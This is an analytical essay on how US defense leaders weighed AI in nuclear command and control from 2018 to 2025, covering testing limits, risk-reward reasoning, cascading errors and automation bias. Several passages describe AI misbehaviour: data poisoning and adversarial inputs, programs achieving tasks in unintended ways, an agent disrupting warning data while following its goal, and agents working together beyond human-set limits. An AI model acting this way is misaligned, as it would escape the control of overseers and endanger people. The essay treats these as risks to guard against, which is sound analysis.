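Three months later, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, set out in more detail what was immature about the technology. Michael Horowitz, who had criticized the dead-hand proposal in August, had also spoken on a panel at the Georgetown conference. The paper describes three weaknesses of machine learning:

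- An adversary can craft data that fools a neural network into a wrong answer, which the network gives with high confidence. In a warning system, that might mean a decoy that the program confidently labels a warhead. Training on such examples helps somewhat, but the authors knew of no full solution.
- An adversary can tamper with the data from which a program learns, so that it learns the wrong thing.
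- A program can learn to do its task in a way its designers did not intend, without any adversary being involved.

For these reasons, Horowitz and colleagues judged machine learning too immature to operate without human control in nuclear operations. This supports Shanahan, though they distinguished machine learning from the older software already in nuclear operations, which follows if-then rules written by experts. That software works well in predictable settings but badly in new ones. Horowitz and colleagues also thought that automation, properly used, could give leaders more time in a crisis. They expected the riskier uses to tempt countries that doubted their ability to retaliate after a first strike, a concern very similar to the one behind the dead-hand article.

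It is harder to say whether tests could ever settle the matter. In January 2025, Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* covered a debate on limited uses of AI in nuclear command between Paul Scharre, one of Horowitz's co-authors, and Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official. Mineiro argued that software could sort warning data faster and so leave the president more of the half hour before a missile arrives. Scharre raised the familiar objection that there has been no nuclear war to learn from. He added that the software might give accurate warnings for years in peacetime and then fail in a crisis, after its good record had led people to stop checking it. If he is right, passing more ordinary tests could make the system more dangerous, because people would trust it in a crisis without good reason.

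Scharre's argument applies to warning but much less to maintenance, where the software runs every day in the conditions it was built for. Mineiro could answer that human analysts have no experience of nuclear war either. Scharre conceded that the lack of data is a problem for people too, but he held that people, unlike AI, adapt to new conditions.

Shanahan later lost confidence in the tests. He wrote in his 2025 article that no existing model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are crucial but insufficient. At Georgetown he had named simulation and wargames among the ways the military would come to understand its AI. He was speaking about AI in general, so the two statements do not quite contradict each other. But if the later one is correct, "a lot of time to test" may never be enough for software whose worst failures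 would appear only in a nuclear crisis.

### AI in other weapons, and rules for it

Shanahan was far more definite about AI in non-nuclear weapons. He did not want to go straight to "lethal autonomous weapons systems", a term that, according to Breaking Defense, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots popularized while seeking a global ban. But he said the United States would use AI in its weapons to gain a competitive advantage, save lives and help deter war. On the Pentagon's timeline, AI would reach command posts before it reached weapons.

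Freedberg described two groups who doubted that a human could be kept in charge of such weapons without problems. Hawks feared that stopping to ask permission would cripple American robots against Russian or Chinese ones with fewer restraints. Doves feared that the military would find human control too easy to bypass. The hawks' worry resembles Lowther and McGiffin's about nuclear command, since in both cases the human takes time that the enemy may not allow. Shanahan's answer for conventional weapons was to let AI help apply force once a human had decided to use it. Nuclear command could divide the work in the same way, and programs there already compose the emergency message after the president has given the order. In the remarks Freedberg quoted, Shanahan did not extend his answer to nuclear command.

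Shanahan was also optimistic that AI could reduce civilian casualties, though never eliminate them, by helping commanders make "more informed judgments about what might be happening." He was talking about conventional war, but nuclear warning centers make the same kind of judgment, and it is hard to see why someone with his optimism would want to keep AI out of nuclear warning forever.

Shanahan said he did not use the term "arms control" for AI and thought it unhelpful, because AI is largely a commercial technology. Arms control usually means agreements that limit weapons, often through treaties and with some way to check compliance. He was more interested in norms, "at least as a starting point", and called discussions about them extremely important. Norms are shared expectations about how states behave, and a state that breaks one may suffer little more than damage to its reputation. Freedberg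 took Shanahan's remarks as discomfort with formal measures that would bind the United States more tightly.

The commercial argument is a good one against a treaty that would limit AI in general. Inspectors can count missile silos, but the same image-recognition program may run in a hospital or a drone, and anyone can copy it. The argument is much weaker against an agreement about one use, because a promise that only a human will order a nuclear launch does not restrict any company's products. Such a promise would be hard to verify, since no nuclear power is likely to let inspectors read its command software, but a norm would also be hard to verify.

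In Freedberg's article, the line about the ultimate human decision directly follows the remarks on norms. Shanahan may have been offering nuclear command as an example of what states should discuss, or Freedberg may have arranged the quotations that way. By 2025, Shanahan's dislike of the term "arms control" had softened, and he was willing to see such talks take place within arms control dialogues, among other settings. He still preferred to start with norms. He thought formal agreements to bar AI from launching nuclear weapons were unlikely in the near term, and he welcomed a nonbinding understanding that the US and Chinese presidents had reached in 2024.

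### How the exception fitted the speech

Shanahan cited Skynet, the defense network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, as an example of "Hollywood-driven" hype that was mostly uninformed, and said he did not see that worst case in his immediate future. That leaves a more ordinary worry, that the military did not yet understand the software well enough to trust it with a decision about nuclear weapons. In the remarks Freedberg quoted, he did not explain how the software might go wrong, or mention false alarms, hacking or officers who defer to a machine.

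His belief that the decision is a human one is a different kind of reason, because better software would not remove it. He gave both reasons almost together at Georgetown, so it is difficult to know which mattered more to him. In 2025, Shanahan wrote that machines cannot replicate the moral judgment and common sense that set people apart, and that the launch decision must therefore remain human. That reasoning would make his refusal permanent. He may not have worked it out by 2019, though the phrase "the ultimate human decision" already suggests it.

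By 25 September, Shanahan had made an exception for nuclear weapons that was not in his prepared JAIC remarks of 30 August, given two weeks after the dead-hand article appeared. In those remarks, he wanted to weave AI "into the very fabric of DOD" and said the department would have succeeded when AI had become ubiquitous. He also looked forward to uses "from the tactical edge to the strategic level", and nuclear forces are the clearest example of the strategic level.

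Ruling out AI in nuclear command did not require Shanahan to give up any part of the JAIC's program, because the center had no nuclear projects. It had received $93 million for fiscal year 2019 and expected more than $200 million for 2020, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon teams with GSA on AI Center of Excellence* (2019). The exception may even have helped him. The JAIC needed technology companies, and the conference's last panel discussed the outcry over Google's work on Project Maven, which Shanahan had led. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told the panel that companies might be more comfortable working with the government if it disclosed more about how it planned to use AI, as Georgetown Security Studies Review reported. Shanahan's statement was a disclosure of that kind, though whether he intended it as one is unclear.

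His remarks on Russia and China were part of the same case for military AI. If restraint and careful testing distinguish the United States, then an exception for nuclear weapons supports that case. His only evidence was that he did not see the same approach in the other two countries. That may well have been true, but much of Russian and Chinese testing of military software would be secret, and his audience had no way to check.

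### From "pause" to "off-limits"

In a digest of nuclear news from the last week of September, CSIS (2019) put the Breaking Defense story at the top and reproduced its headline and subheading, but none of the quotations. Readers learned that there would be "no AI" in nuclear command and that the JAIC would not automate a nuclear response, but not that Shanahan had said "pause" or that he had blamed the state of the technology in 2019.

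The January 2025 article in Breaking Defense opened with a similar statement, that the US military was trying AI on everything from contracts to global operations but that nuclear command and control was the one area that had remained "off-limits". The article does not name Shanahan, so the phrase may not come from him. It is firmer than his "pause" because it implies a rule, and he had announced none. The article goes on to describe a debate about how far such a limit should reach. Neither Mineiro nor Scharre wanted a computer to decide on a launch, but they disagreed about the lesser uses that Shanahan had left open.

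Shanahan's own later position was less absolute. He wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, but he thought it likely to enter them over the next decade. He expected AI to be highly valuable in warhead design and in keeping weapons safe and secure. For other uses he wanted detailed studies first, with outright prohibitions wherever the studies showed that the combined effects were too dangerous. He also warned that AI in conventional weapons and intelligence systems could shape nuclear decisions without the decision-makers knowing it. The Georgetown quotations do not address this problem, and a ban on AI in nuclear command would not prevent it. Researchers can now cite his own article for his considered view, as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a study of how large language models behave in nuclear scenarios,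 does in its references.

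## Shanahan at the Naval Academy: weighing risk against reward

Shanahan told a panel audience at the U.S. Naval Academy in Annapolis, Maryland, that AI was not ready for nuclear command and control or for missile defense. Conservative Daily News' *DOD Focuses Early AI Use on ‘Low Consequence’ Applications* reprints the Department of Defense news service's story on the panel. At Georgetown he had given two reasons for caution, that the technology was immature and that the decision to launch is a human one. Only the first appears in the Annapolis story, where he turned it into something close to a test by saying the military should put AI into a critical system once someone has proven that the reward outweighs the risk.

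### When the panel took place

The reprint is undated, and the story places the panel only "last week". The panel was most likely part of "The Promise and Risk of the AI Revolution", a one-day conference that the academy hosted with the Naval Institute on 22 October 2019. The U.S. Naval Academy's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE CONFERENCE TO TAKE PLACE AT NAVAL ACADEMY* (2019) lists Shanahan among the panelists. But the story does not name the conference, so he could have spoken at Annapolis on another day.

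If the October date is right, the panel came 67 days after the dead-hand article of 16 August 2019 and 27 days after Georgetown, so it can't show that Shanahan's reservation about nuclear command predated the article. The habit of starting with easy work did predate it. The department's strategy summary of February 2019 listed predictive maintenance and the automation of routine office tasks, as DSIAC reported, and Shanahan described the helicopter project to the Senate in March. He may have applied to nuclear weapons a rule he had been following all year.

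### Starting where mistakes are cheap

"We start with low-consequence use cases for a reason," Shanahan said at Annapolis. He explained that their narrowness makes the results easier to assess. A good first project is therefore one where a failure does little harm and people can tell whether the software worked. The helicopter project meets both conditions. If a program predicts that a gearbox will fail within fifty flying hours, a mechanic can inspect it, and over time people can use the maintenance records to check how often the predictions were right.

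Before choosing a project, Shanahan wanted to know whether AI suited the problem. In his 30 August statement, which JAIC published, he said he could not overstate the importance of studying how the users work and what data they have, and that he had not yet found any "AI easy buttons".

A project can have one of the two properties without the other. On 4 September, Shanahan told a cybersecurity conference in Washington that data for maintenance and disaster relief are easy to label, while data from computer networks are much harder. A program needs a baseline of normal traffic to detect an intruder, and the department's 24 cybersecurity service providers all collected data in slightly different ways, according to *Cyber Ops to Gain Speed, Accuracy From AI* (Vergun, 2019). The JAIC worked on network defense anyway. Nuclear warning has a similar difficulty, because a program that looks for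 signs of an attack needs a baseline of ordinary activity, including what an adversary's forces do during an exercise.

The table applies the two properties to the uses of AI that Shanahan discussed in 2019. The entries on cost and detection are illustrations, not his words.

| Use of AI | What a failure could cost | How people would find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helicopter maintenance | A wasted inspection, or a missed fault that a mechanic may still catch | The part fails or it doesn't |
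| Wildfire response | Crews go to the wrong place | Pilots and crews see where the fire is |
| Network defense | An intruder gets in, or analysts chase false alarms | Often slowly |
| Operational planning | A plan that fails in war | Partly in exercises, fully only in a war |
| Missile defense | A warhead gets through, or an interceptor hits the wrong object | Partly in staged tests, fully only in an attack |
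| Nuclear command and control | A mistaken launch, or no answer to a real attack | Partly in exercises, fully only in a nuclear crisis |

The first three were JAIC projects. Shanahan ruled out the last two for now and treated operational planning as tempting but unproven.

### Comparing the reward with the risk

For critical systems, Shanahan asked who incurs the risk, what the risk is to the mission and to the force, and whether it is worth accepting. "I can't show the rewards right now on mission-critical systems," he said, and added that nobody else had proven that the rewards justified the risks. This reasoning put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to use the software, and a commander's belief that an AI tool would probably help was not enough to meet it.

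A simple calculation shows how demanding this is, although Shanahan gave no formula. Let *B* be the benefit when the software works, *C* the cost when it fails, and *p* the probability that it fails. Using it pays on average when

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *C*, which is the same as *p* < *B* / (*B* + *C*).

If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, the software only has to be right slightly more than half the time. If a failure does a million times as much harm, the software can fail at most about once in a million uses.

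Proving such a low failure rate is even harder. By a common rule of thumb, testers who run a program *n* times without a failure can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in a million, they would need about three million runs without a failure under realistic conditions. A helicopter fleet produces many maintenance records, but nobody can stage three million realistic nuclear crises.

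This standard is harsh and arguably unfair, because nobody has proven that human warning crews fail less than once in a million times either. It would be fairer to compare the system with AI to the same system without it. If the software prevented more false alarms than it caused, the reduction in risk would itself be the reward. The Annapolis story does not include Shanahan's baseline. Even with a fairer baseline, someone would have to show that the software was better than the crews in a crisis, and evidence for that would be just as scarce.

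### Two years of planning in two weeks

Shanahan's example of a large reward was military planning. He said every combatant command wanted help with decision support and asked how to produce an operational plan in two weeks instead of two years. Combatant commands are the top operational commands of the US military, each responsible for a region or a function.

Shanahan did not object to this in principle. He thought the time saved would be valuable, but only if the AI got the plan right, and he believed it was not yet doing so.

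STRATCOM, which is in charge of the nuclear forces, is a combatant command, so if Shanahan meant "every single combatant command" literally, it was also asking for decision support. He may have been speaking loosely. But planning is one of the five functions of nuclear command, and a planner with two weeks has time to check the software's work, while a president with a few minutes does not. His example suggests that some parts of nuclear command could pass the test long before others, even though the story treats nuclear command as a single item.

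The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* draws finer distinctions within the nuclear enterprise. Using AI to model how warheads age carries less operational risk because the work stays largely inside the Department of Energy, while decision support and early warning have much higher stakes. The paper also warns that a poorly secured model could leak technical data about nuclear weapons even if its forecasts were excellent. An application can therefore be dangerous even when its output seems low-consequence. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) takes a position close to Shanahan's test. It identifies opportunities in planning and predictive maintenance but prioritizes avoiding catastrophic risks and preserving human judgment in critical decisions.

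### Nuclear command alongside missile defense

According to the story's paraphrase, Shanahan held AI back from both fields because far more is at stake there if it "doesn't work as expected". He was worried about a malfunction, such as a program that mistakes a satellite launch for an attack, rather than a machine with aims of its own.

Missile defense, like nuclear warning, allows little time, rarely faces a real attack, and has to work against adversaries who will try to deceive the sensors. But the decision to fire an interceptor at an incoming missile is not reserved for the president, and few people would call it the ultimate human decision. By grouping missile defense with nuclear command, Shanahan treated nuclear command as one of several systems in which the consequences of failure are too severe. The moral reason he had hinted at in Georgetown would have set nuclear command apart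 from the others.

The grouping also obscures the difference between missile defense software that fails to stop a warhead, which adds to the harm of an attack someone else has already started, and software that causes a mistaken nuclear launch, which would start the war. A test based on the size of the possible loss should be much stricter for nuclear launch than for missile defense, but the story does not report Shanahan making that distinction on the panel.

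### Why the answer was "not yet"

Weighing risk against reward cannot produce a permanent ban, because the result can change when either one does. Shanahan's language fits this, as the story quotes him saying "right now" four times, including in "that's not where any of us are interested in heading right now". He also said that no part of the Department of Defense "cannot benefit from AI", which, taken literally, includes the nuclear forces. "Any of us" suggests that others agreed with him, but he cited no policy that would have kept them from changing their minds.

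Nuclear command could pass the test if the software became more reliable, but also if the reward rose while the software stayed the same. Lowther and McGiffin had argued that faster missiles were leaving the president too little time. If they were right, software that saved three minutes would become more valuable every year, and a commander might eventually accept a risk that Shanahan refused in 2019. The same time pressure that led to the dead-hand proposal would therefore make the test easier to pass, whereas a rule that a human must always decide would still hold, at least on paper.

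Shanahan also described obstacles that might make "not yet" last a long time. The department budgeted in five-year cycles and planned weapons around milestones five to ten years apart, while commercial companies could quickly update an algorithm and return it to use. He wanted the military to move faster. In nuclear systems, quick updates would create a problem he did not mention in the story. Evidence about one version of a program may not apply to the next, so a team that changed its software every month might never finish proving that it was safe.

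### Errors that spread between systems

Shanahan returned to the subject in September 2025 in *Arms Control Today*, the magazine of the Arms Control Association. He wrote that the risks to stability from much faster nuclear decisions, or from less human involvement in a launch, were likely to outweigh the benefits. He also thought there might be no better case than nuclear operations for applying the precautionary principle, which holds that anyone who wants to introduce something potentially disastrous should first show that it is safe.

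His view of the danger had changed more. The Annapolis test judges one application at a time, which works if the harm comes from the application that fails. Much of the 2025 article is about harm from interactions between applications, including some that would each pass such a test.

The first mechanism is the cascading error. Suppose a program mistakes fuel trucks in a satellite image for mobile missile launchers. A second program, which tracks the adversary's forces, then reports that the launchers have left their bases. A third combines this movement with other signs and raises its estimate of the likelihood of an attack. The president's advisers see three matching warnings, although all three come from the same misread image.

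If three programs each make a mistake 5 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together about once in 8,000 cases. If all three depend on the same input, and that input is wrong 5 percent of the time, they can all be wrong in one case out of 20. The warning system guards against this by confirming an attack with both radar and infrared, but only if the software that processes the two kinds of data does not share a flaw.

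Shanahan notes that an adversary could deliberately cause the original error by corrupting the data, hardware or software. Once many models feed each other, a small mistake in one program could have disproportionate effects.

Shanahan treats emergent behavior as a related risk. Behavior is emergent when simple parts interact to produce a result that nobody programmed. For example, one country's software might recommend more reconnaissance flights whenever it detects more enemy radars, while the enemy's software switches on more radars whenever it detects more flights. Together, the two programs would escalate a crisis even though each was following its instructions. Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that anyone had yet fielded a truly self-learning AI system, so this part of his argument was a forecast.

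### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

Automation bias can occur without any unusual failure. A warning officer might normally telephone a radar site to check a strange signal, but if the screen shows an attack with "99.9 percent confidence" and the officer has four minutes, the call may seem pointless.

Even a very good program could produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose it examines 1,000 suspicious events a year, wrongly labels one in 1,000 as an attack, and never misses a real one. It would raise about one false alarm a year. If a real attack came once in a century, there would be about 100 false alarms for every true one, so any given alarm would have roughly a 1 percent chance of being real. These numbers are invented, but the same effect occurs whenever a program looks for something extremely rare. An officer who took 99.9 percent accuracy to mean a 99.9 percent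 chance of attack would be badly wrong.

If a good record leads people to stop checking the software, as Scharre warned, the kind of evidence that would satisfy the Annapolis test might also weaken human oversight. Shanahan adds that an adversary could exploit this lack of checking by using AI-generated audio or video to fake crisis statements from political or military leaders, or by tailoring disinformation to distort the indicators that warning staff watch.

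In a note to the article, he says he is "equally wary" of the opposite bias, in which people dismiss a machine that is right and follow their instincts. A crew that has seen many false alarms might ignore a real one. Training officers to distrust the software would therefore reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other. Officers would need to know when the software tends to be wrong, and nobody has much data on that for a nuclear crisis.

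### AI outside the nuclear system

Shanahan thought AI would almost certainly enter the intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and networks that surround nuclear command. AI could then affect advice on nuclear options without entering the nuclear command system itself. For instance, an image-recognition program built for conventional targeting could report nuclear-capable missiles near a border. An analyst could include the finding in a daily summary without mentioning the program, and two days later the president's advisers could treat it as established fact while discussing nuclear options. Unlike an officer in front of a warning screen, they would not know that the finding came from software.

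Similar systems were already in use in conventional war. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command Control Communications* (2025) cites Gospel, an Israeli system that processes battlefield data and recommends actions, and reports that Ukraine had also deployed AI for intelligence analysis and reconnaissance. These examples show that one half of Shanahan's scenario, AI shaping what commanders believe about a war, was already occurring, but they do not show that such software has influenced a nuclear decision.

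An adversary's use of AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war indirectly. Submarines and mobile launchers deter a first strike because an enemy cannot find them all. If an adversary used AI to track them reliably, a president might fear losing the ability to retaliate and feel pressure to use the weapons early. This could happen even to a state that had kept all AI out of its own nuclear forces. Shanahan thought even a mistaken belief about another country's AI could be destabilizing.

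He proposed that experts, including people from technology companies, map how AI in conventional systems might affect nuclear decisions, from the most likely effects to the most dangerous, and give the results to senior leaders. The proposal is sensible but would be very difficult to carry out. He described the number of connected networks as staggering, and any map would need constant revision as the services updated their software.

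### Language models and agents

Shanahan considered large language models an "immediate and underestimated risk", although they seem far removed from nuclear weapons. US agencies were already trying them, and the government had approved several for experiments, including the military chatbots NIPRGPT and CamoGPT. An intelligence analyst might ask such a model to condense forty reports into one page. If the model drops the word "unconfirmed" from a report about warhead movements, a rumor will read as fact, and the people who prepare military options may never see the original report.

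Shanahan judged the models of that time too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Better models may be less brittle but just as opaque, and more convincing writing can make their remaining mistakes harder to notice. At a minimum, he wanted leaders to require people to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that supported nuclear options. Disclosure would help with the analyst's one-page summary, but it would help less if the summary had passed through several other documents first. Shanahan acknowledged that the output of these tools can reach nuclear planning without attribution.

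His last concern was AI agents, programs that take actions to pursue a goal with little or no human direction. An agent with the right permissions could restart a congested server, whereas a chatbot might only suggest doing so. If the server also carried missile-warning data, an agent told to keep a military network running smoothly might interrupt that data during a crisis by following its instructions.

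Operators could forbid the agent to touch that server, but Shanahan expected it to be much harder to enforce what an advanced agent must not do than to direct it toward a task. This is plausible, because a task can be stated in a sentence, while the list of harmful ways to accomplish it has no obvious end. He wanted both kinds of instruction in place before agents were used anywhere near nuclear command, and he left open whether they could ever be used in it safely.

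The method Shanahan described at Annapolis also works less well for AI agents. He had started with narrow uses because their results were easy to assess. The Institute for Security and Technology describes how AI has since moved from narrow systems toward flexible tools that plan and carry out complex tasks by themselves. Testers can check gearbox forecasts against what happened to the gearboxes, but they have no list of everything an agent might do.

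In another note, Shanahan writes that language models and agents might work together toward goals that go beyond or against the limits people had set. This is still far from Skynet, which he had dismissed at Georgetown as Hollywood hype, but it is a different danger from a program misreading a sensor, and the Annapolis story includes nothing like it.

### Did no state intend to use AI in NC3?

In the same article, Shanahan wrote that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal NC2 decision-making procedures. He also quoted Gen. Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, who had told a Senate subcommittee on 26 March 2025 that "USSTRATCOM will use AI/ML [machine learning] to enable and accelerate decision-making". Cotton added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority and accountability.

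The two statements are hard to reconcile. "Will use" expresses an intention, STRATCOM runs the nuclear forces, and Shanahan includes decision-making among the five functions he assigns to NC2.

Shanahan could answer that his claim was limited to *direct* integration and *formal* procedures. STRATCOM makes many decisions unrelated to a launch, such as how to schedule maintenance, and software that helps its staff prepare a briefing might count as indirect. Cotton's two quoted sentences, which are separated by an ellipsis, do not specify which decisions he meant. But Shanahan does not explain where direct integration begins. If a program ranks the president's options, it is difficult to call its influence indirect just because an officer presents them.

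Shanahan quoted Cotton with approval, as an example of the public commitment to human control that leaders should make. Yet in the first half of the quotation Cotton promises faster decisions, and Shanahan had just warned that greatly accelerating nuclear decisions would probably do more harm than good. As quoted, Cotton's "accelerate" could mean speeding up the analysis that precedes the president's decision or speeding up the decision itself. If software sorts warning data in one minute instead of three, the president has two more minutes to think, unless the staff then expect an answer two minutes sooner.

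Air Force and Space Force officers had been more specific in public earlier that year, on a panel about AI's role in NC3 at the Air & Space Forces Association's 2025 Warfare Symposium. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* describes one use they discussed, which was choosing a safe route for messages when signals are moving in many directions and an enemy may have compromised some of them. According to remarks TWZ quotes, a human operator could not work out which path was secure, "so AI has to be part of that". Carrying messages is the communications part of NC3, so this would be direct integration by any ordinary meaning.

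The officers were discussing what AI could do, not describing a funded program. They also insisted that a machine alone would never decide to use nuclear weapons, although they accepted a human who was only *on* the loop for some of the work. Shanahan's claim holds up if it means that no government had announced a plan to let AI order or authorize a launch. As a claim about all of NC3, it was already too strong for the United States when he made it. The lack of public evidence about Russia and China shows very little, because both keep such plans secret.

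## What Strategic Command's leaders said, 2018–2021

Unlike Shanahan, the commanders of STRATCOM were responsible for the nuclear command system and for planning its replacement. In April 2018, two months before the Pentagon created the JAIC, a reporter asked Air Force Gen. John Hyten, then the commander, how AI would affect NC3. "I think AI can play an important part," Hyten replied, according to Breaking Defense's *STRATCOM’s Hyten On B-21, Columbia Class, NC3*. He added that anything in the nuclear enterprise "has to have people in place at critical points". He said that there could be no mistakes and that somebody had to check.

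The question was practical because Hyten had just sent the chairman of the Joint Chiefs his operational requirements for the next generation of NC3. The article does not report whether those requirements mentioned AI. Hyten assumed that AI might have a place in the new system and stated the condition he would attach to it. He was not rejecting anyone's proposal, since the dead-hand article appeared sixteen months later.

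### Which points are critical

Hyten may have named the critical points, but the quotation has an ellipsis right after that phrase, so any list he gave is missing. His account of a missile alert, earlier in the same article, gives a good idea of what he meant. Alerts are common because the satellites also detect the smaller rockets that armies and militias fire in the Middle East and elsewhere. Each time, his first thought was whether the alert was valid. "That's why you have humans at the radars and at the missile operations centers," he said. If it is valid, the head of Northern Command judges whether the missile threatens North America, while STRATCOM works out whether it endangers US or allied assets.

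People therefore make several judgments before the president has anything to decide. If these are the critical points, Hyten wanted people to control more than the launch decision. For example, a program might merge the radar and satellite data, classify the result as an attack, and send the warning to the president without anyone checking it. That would break Hyten's rule even if only a human could order a launch. Hyten was still willing to let AI into the system, which Shanahan hesitated to do.

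Breaking Defense pointed out that Pentagon policy allowed for humans either in the loop or on the loop. Hyten insisted on the first, saying "in this case there have to be humans in the loop." The words "in this case" suggest that he would have accepted a smaller human role elsewhere.

It helps to have people along the way because errors accumulate as a warning passes through several programs. If there are ten programs, each right 99 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all ten will be right only about 90 percent of the time. A person who catches nine out of ten of the resulting errors would reduce the share of wrong warnings from about 10 percent to about 1 percent. But this person needs a source of information besides the programs, such as a phone line to the radar crew. Hyten did not discuss the problem that someone who sees only the final display has nothing to check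 it against.

Hyten's reason was the consequences of a mistake, and he did not limit it to the technology of 2018, whereas Shanahan later limited his to "today". Still, if software one day caught errors better than people did, "somebody has to check" would no longer be an argument for a human. In the remarks quoted, Hyten did not say that the decision belongs to people for moral reasons.

### What a commander could require

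Hyten's interview was not binding, but he was in a position to turn his condition into a requirement. In *Statement of John E. Hyten*, his written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 26 February, Hyten (2019) described the division of NC3 responsibilities that the secretary of defense had approved the previous October. STRATCOM's commander became responsible for operations, requirements and systems engineering across all of NC3. An under secretary of defense oversaw acquisition and resources, and the services continued to buy the equipment.

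Adm. Charles Richard, who succeeded Hyten in November 2019, explained the division of labor to the Defense Writers Group when a reporter asked about new satellites. STRATCOM states what it needs operationally, the Air Force and Space Force translate that into technical requirements, and their program offices build the system. This arrangement could let AI enter NC3 without anyone at STRATCOM having asked for it. For example, STRATCOM might ask that a message reach a submarine within a certain time even if half the relays are gone, and a contractor could decide that machine learning was the best way to achieve this. For the final specifications to require that a person check the result, STRATCOM would have to include that requirement in its original statement of needs.

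Hyten did not repeat in his testimony what he had told the reporter. He listed AI among the technologies that China was pursuing through research, forced transfer of intellectual property and cyber theft. He did not mention AI in the part on NC3, although he promised improved "decision support tools to the President" and positive control of the nuclear forces at all times, even during a nuclear attack. Positive control means that the forces do what the president orders and nothing else.

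Much of the testimony is about speed. Hyten complained that the military had come to expect the removal of all risk from everything it did, and he quoted Adm. Hyman Rickover, who built the nuclear navy: "Success teaches us nothing, only failure teaches." He wanted "some healthy failures" and rapid prototyping, including in NC3. This seems to conflict with his statement ten months earlier that there could be no mistakes, but the two are compatible if the failures happen in prototypes and the finished system must have none. Prototypes and the finished system are harder to separate when the system, in Hyten's words, "must continually change", since each change puts something relatively new into service.

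Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, of the Bay Area think tank Technology for Global Security, took the opposite view of failure. They wrote in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (2019) that the software industry's motto "Fail fast, fail often" does not apply to nuclear command. They were otherwise closer to Hyten than to Shanahan, and thought AI was certain to enter NC3 because older kinds of it were already there.

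It is unclear whether Hyten ever answered the dead-hand article in public. When Reiner and Wehsener responded to it in November 2019, they quoted his remark from April 2018. They included only the first half, that AI can play an important part, and left out what he said about people at critical points. A reader who knew Hyten only from their article and Shanahan only from the headline "No AI For Nuclear Command & Control" would have thought the two generals flatly disagreed, although their full remarks are much closer together.

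### The NC3 Enterprise Center

To carry out his new duties, Hyten set up the NC3 Enterprise Center, which he expected to begin work in 2019. Its second director, Rear Adm. Ronald Fritzmeier, compared it to an orchestra conductor when he spoke to the Defense Writers Group. The center bought nothing itself, but it ran a board that coordinated technical standards so that different services' systems would work together. It was the natural place to write any rules for AI across the roughly two hundred systems, but Fritzmeier did not mention AI that day.

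His predecessor, Elizabeth Durham Ruiz, had mentioned AI. Reiner and Wehsener quote her as saying that the modernization effort needed to "grow" more specialists, including systems engineers, data scientists, cognitive scientists, and experts in AI and machine learning. The only reason she gave was the need for a long-term workforce, and she did not rule out any use of AI. Her remark is decent evidence that the center expected to deal with AI, but weak evidence that it planned to install any, because an office also needs such specialists to judge contractors' claims or work out how an adversary's AI might attack the network.

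Reiner and Wehsener tried to estimate how much of NC3 could use deep learning, which is machine learning based on neural networks with many layers. They identified 99 NC3 systems from unclassified sources and, after interviewing specialists in AI and NC3, judged that about 39 percent were plausible candidates. From this they concluded that "93-plus" systems in the whole enterprise could end up with deep learning. Most of their examples involve communications, such as signal processing and submarine radio rooms.

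That figure seems to be 39 percent of 240, the highest available estimate of the number of systems. With the 204 that Richard gave, it would be about 80. Both figures assume that the secret systems resemble the publicly documented ones, which is doubtful. Reiner and Wehsener were estimating what was possible in 2019, and they said that none of the designers they had spoken with intended to put deep learning into these systems.

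They believed there was probably an "intense internal debate" in the government about AI and NC3. Their evidence was the dead-hand article, Hyten's sentence, Ruiz's recruiting needs and a Defense Science Board task force on the command system used by national leaders. This evidence shows that people were thinking about the subject, but hardly that they were debating it intensely.

### Richard and the loss of warning time

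In four long public conversations between July 2020 and the summer of 2021, Richard did not mention AI, and nobody asked him about it. The Defense Writers Group session in January 2021 was explicitly about NC3 and drew the largest attendance in its moderator's three years running the group. Reporters there asked about missiles, bombers, Russian hackers and whether Richard would carry out an order from President Trump to strike Iran.

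Richard's silence on AI does not show whether he had ruled it out or approved it. He told the reporters that he could not go into many details and that he had a full list of what the first increment of the new system would contain, but he kept most of the list to himself. AI may have been on it. His comments on other subjects do show how he thought about the problems that had led Lowther and McGiffin to AI.

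Richard accepted that warning time was shrinking. When a reporter asked about STRATCOM's study of how to detect and assess attacks by new weapons, including hypersonic ones, he answered that much of nuclear command assumed a certain amount of warning. The country would have to either make sure that assumption held or change its posture, meaning how it bases its forces and how ready it keeps them. In a Hudson Institute interview, *A Conversation with Admiral Richard*, he told Heinrichs that the first thing to address was the ability to track a missile from launch to impact. More warning allows a more relaxed posture. He recalled that the United States had once had no warning at all and had compensated through the way it set up its bomber bases.

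This answer to attack-time compression differs from the one in the dead-hand article. If missiles arrive sooner, a country can move or disperse its forces so that it has less to lose by waiting and doesn't need to decide faster. Lowther and McGiffin had considered a similar idea as part of a stronger second strike and objected to the cost. Richard did not estimate the cost of his version, and he said he was not recommending a return to the old bases.

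Richard also shared the fear that a vulnerable command system weakens deterrence. At STRATCOM's deterrence symposium in September 2021, Senator Deb Fischer said that deterrence is more likely to fail if adversaries think they can defeat nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in a disarming first strike. Richard endorsed her remarks, according to U.S. Strategic Command's *2021 US Strategic Command Deterrence Symposium, Fireside Chat* (2021). They discussed modernizing the system as the remedy.

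### "No president ever has to make a time-urgent decision"

In a webinar on 7 May 2021, Richard said that no president ever has to make a "time-urgent decision" and that he himself is not allowed to write a plan that requires one (transcript in Brookings Institution, *The Future of Strategic Deterrence and Nuclear Modernization*, 2021). If he was right, the main argument for an automated response fails, because the president can always wait.

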